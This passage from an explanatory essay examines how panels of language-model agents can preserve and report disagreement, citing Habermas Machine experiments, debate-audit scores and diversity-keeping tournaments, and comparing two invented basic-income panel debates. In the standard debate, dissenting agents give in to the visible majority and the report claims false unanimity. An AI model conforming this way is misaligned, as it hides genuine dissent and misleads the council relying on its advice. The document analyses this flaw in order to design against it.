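Other systems report more than one position. *EJAI* (2026), built for environmental disputes over data centres, gives two agents the same evidence and sets out their disagreement in a matrix. Its benchmark tests whether the positions stay distinct and whether rebuttals are based on the shared evidence. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two methods for human groups. Pol.is has people vote on each other's statements and groups those who vote alike. A method by Fish and colleagues picks a short list of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

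A report like this can still underrepresent minority views if a language model writes all of it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that summaries written by language models have this flaw and also depend on the order of the contributions. It would be safer for the agents that hold a position to write the case for it. Simply asking agents which answers are acceptable doesn't work either. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents vote for as many answers as they liked, the agents often voted for all of them, and 59% of the debates ended without a decision.

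Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a different aim in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a group of people can endorse. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions for a final vote.

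In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, not professionals. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase among people who only read each other's opinions.

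The statements reflected minority views. The minority averaged 29% of a group, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the text. But people still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. These changes could have been reasonable, but the experiment had no outside list of defensible positions to check what people gave up.

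The argument for seeking common ground is that people have to live together under the decision. If residents who disagree about basic income can all endorse a plan to simplify benefit applications, the council can start on that immediately. A statement can also describe the disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every view it describes.

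One argument against this approach is that a group can often agree by leaving out the difficult part. Everyone on the panel could sign "the city should do more for residents in poverty", but that wouldn't help the council choose a scheme. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

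Which aim is better depends partly on who is agreeing. A resident's endorsement of a plan is evidence that someone affected by it can accept it, but an AI agent's endorsement isn't, because the agent won't pay the taxes or receive the money. The case for setting out the disagreement is therefore stronger when a panel of AI agents is advising a council. The council could then use something like the Habermas Machine with the people affected.

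### Auditing how a panel reached its answer

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, offer a way to examine a debate that has no answer key. Their framework, developed mainly at Virginia Tech, records each agent's position in each round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language model also grades the reasoning in every message from 0 to 1. Four scores follow from these records:

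- Engagement is the average size of agents' changes of position, with well-reasoned changes counting for more.
- Responsiveness reflects how often agents move closer to the average position of the others, again weighted by reasoning.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 if agents draw others towards their positions equally and 1 if a single agent has all the influence.
- Balance is low if most of the convergence happens in one round, or if the spread of positions keeps growing and shrinking.

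The main part of the balance score is 1 minus the share of the total fall in spread that happens in the round with the largest fall. This part is 0 if the basic income panel goes from 4–3 to 7–0 in a single round, and 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, if its spread falls to zero in four equal steps.

Human annotators compared pairs of debates on politics and city planning and chose the one with the better deliberation. The average of the four scores matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic and models. Judging the debates by whether the agents had reached consensus matched it only 51% to 57% of the time. But the researchers had asked annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are much the same qualities the scores measure.

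On exam questions where the first majority was wrong, debates with high engagement scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of that gap comes from how engagement is scored, because the score rises when agents change their answers, and a panel can rarely recover from a wrong majority unless they do.

The framework can flag a sudden collapse or a dominant agent, which makes it useful for the cause test, but it is less suited to protecting a lasting disagreement. If all seven agents weigh the objections carefully and keep their positions, engagement and responsiveness are both zero, just as they would be if the agents had ignored each other. A dissenter who gives in to the majority with a fluent explanation improves both scores. Pitre and colleagues designed the framework for agents trying to reach a shared position, so a council that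 wants to preserve disagreement would also need the survival test.

### A winner from each group of ideas

Tournaments can protect alternatives by ranking ideas within groups of similar ones. Suppose the council's tournament rates three versions of the citywide payment at 1,290, 1,280 and 1,265, two versions of targeted benefits at 1,240 and 1,215, and the district trial at 1,205. The top three are all citywide payments. If the system keeps the highest-rated idea from each group instead, the reader also sees a version of targeted benefits and the district trial.

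As a related safeguard, the Habermas Machine counts votes using a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting their support and letting a rival win. This protects the choice of a single winner, but near-copies can still fill the other places on a list.

The best evidence for keeping group winners comes from robotics. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm (2015) sorts possible designs by type and keeps the best of each. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully and colleagues used it to give a six-legged robot thousands of ways to walk. After they damaged the robot, it tried some of the stored gaits and in under two minutes found one that worked. If taxpayers began to leave, a council might want its second-best kind of scheme for the same reason. But the robot could measure its own walking speed, and no such measure exists for how good a policy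 is once people disagree about its aims.

The result depends heavily on how the system forms the groups. If it groups ideas by wording, it might put a monthly payment for everyone together with a monthly payment for the poorest and then drop one of them, whereas grouping by the priority each scheme serves would keep both. Splitting one group into two also gives that kind of idea a second place on the list. And a weak group's winner takes up a reader's time or a laboratory's budget, so the system needs a minimum standard for giving an idea a protected place.

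### The same panel under two designs

The two invented cases below show how the basic income panel might fare in a standard debate and in one that combines several of these designs.

In the standard debate, seven copies of one model answer, and four say yes. All of them read the other answers and can see which is more popular. Two of the three dissenters switch after the first round and the last one after the second. The council receives this:

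> The panel unanimously recommends a universal basic income. It would reach residents who miss out on existing benefits and would be simple to administer. The panel considered concerns about cost and concluded that the city could manage them.

In the redesigned debate, the seven agents run on different models and all have the same documents. They answer alone, again splitting four to three, and the system saves their answers. They then read each other's arguments without names or vote counts, and must point to a specific claim if they change position. One dissenter discovers that it misread the budget table and switches to yes. One supporter switches to a trial in a single district, because nobody can say how many taxpayers would leave. The others answer the objections to their views and keep them. The agents on each side write their own part of the report:

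> Four agents favour a citywide basic income, two favour larger targeted benefits and one favours a trial in one district. The first vote was four to three. One agent has since corrected a budget error, and another changed its answer because it lacked evidence about taxpayers moving away. We agree on the likely costs and effects, apart from how many taxpayers would leave. A basic income would reach people who never apply for benefits, while targeted benefits would give the poorest residents more for the same money. On our scores, a basic income is better if reaching more people gets over 44% of the weight, and targeted benefits are better otherwise. The council should reconsider if taxpayers begin to leave or if its priorities change. A two-year trial would help show whether taxpayers would leave, but it could not show how people would respond to a permanent payment.

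The longer report corrects the budget error and drops the argument that depended on it, so it doesn't preserve disagreement for its own sake. It also shows the council that its main task is to choose a priority. But it takes longer to read, and the debate behind it costs more to run. The designs might also interfere with each other. For example, agents that have to justify every change may keep their answers even when they should change them.

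### Acting on one answer while recording dissent

The council still has to choose, and courts have long made decisions without claiming to be unanimous. When the US Supreme Court is divided, the majority's ruling settles the case and binds lower courts. Judges who disagree can publish a dissent, which has no legal force. Judges who support the result for different reasons can publish a concurrence, which would suit two agents that support basic income for incompatible reasons.

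A dissent can matter much later. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway carriages by race, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. His published opinion didn't stop the ruling from taking effect, but it left later lawyers a worked-out argument against it. In 1954, the court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools, and Harlan's opinion is now far more admired than the majority's.

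Some courts don't publish dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its deliberations secret, which protects its judges from pressure by the governments that decide whether to reappoint them. A single judgment may also carry more authority. AI agents don't need protection from that pressure, but a council's answer may also carry more authority without a published dissent. For example, opponents of a basic income could quote the panel's dissent in every later argument about the scheme.

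A council that followed the courts' example would adopt one scheme, publish the vote and attach the minority's reasons. This is close to the "deliberative acceptance" that Beatty and Moore recommended. The council could also name events that would make it reconsider, such as a fall in the number of taxpayers. To avoid false balance, it could attach a dissent only if the dissenters had answered the strongest objection to their view.

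The table compares the designs on the five tests. "Tested" means an experiment has measured something close to that test, often on a different kind of question, whether or not the design did well. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect an effect but no direct measurement, and "unknown" means there is neither.

| Design | Survival | Reasons | Cause | Openness | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
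| Blind first answers | Tested | Argued | Argued | Argued | Unknown |
| Limits on who sees whom | Tested | Tested | Argued | Unknown | Unknown |
| Different models | Tested | Tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Different standards | Tested | Argued | Unknown | Argued | Argued |
| A stated reason for each change | Argued | Tested | Tested | Unknown | Argued |
| Several positions with their grounds | Argued | Argued | Unknown | Argued | Argued |
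| A winner from each group of ideas | Argued | Unknown | Unknown | Argued | Argued |
| One decision with recorded dissent | Argued | Argued | Unknown | Argued | Argued |
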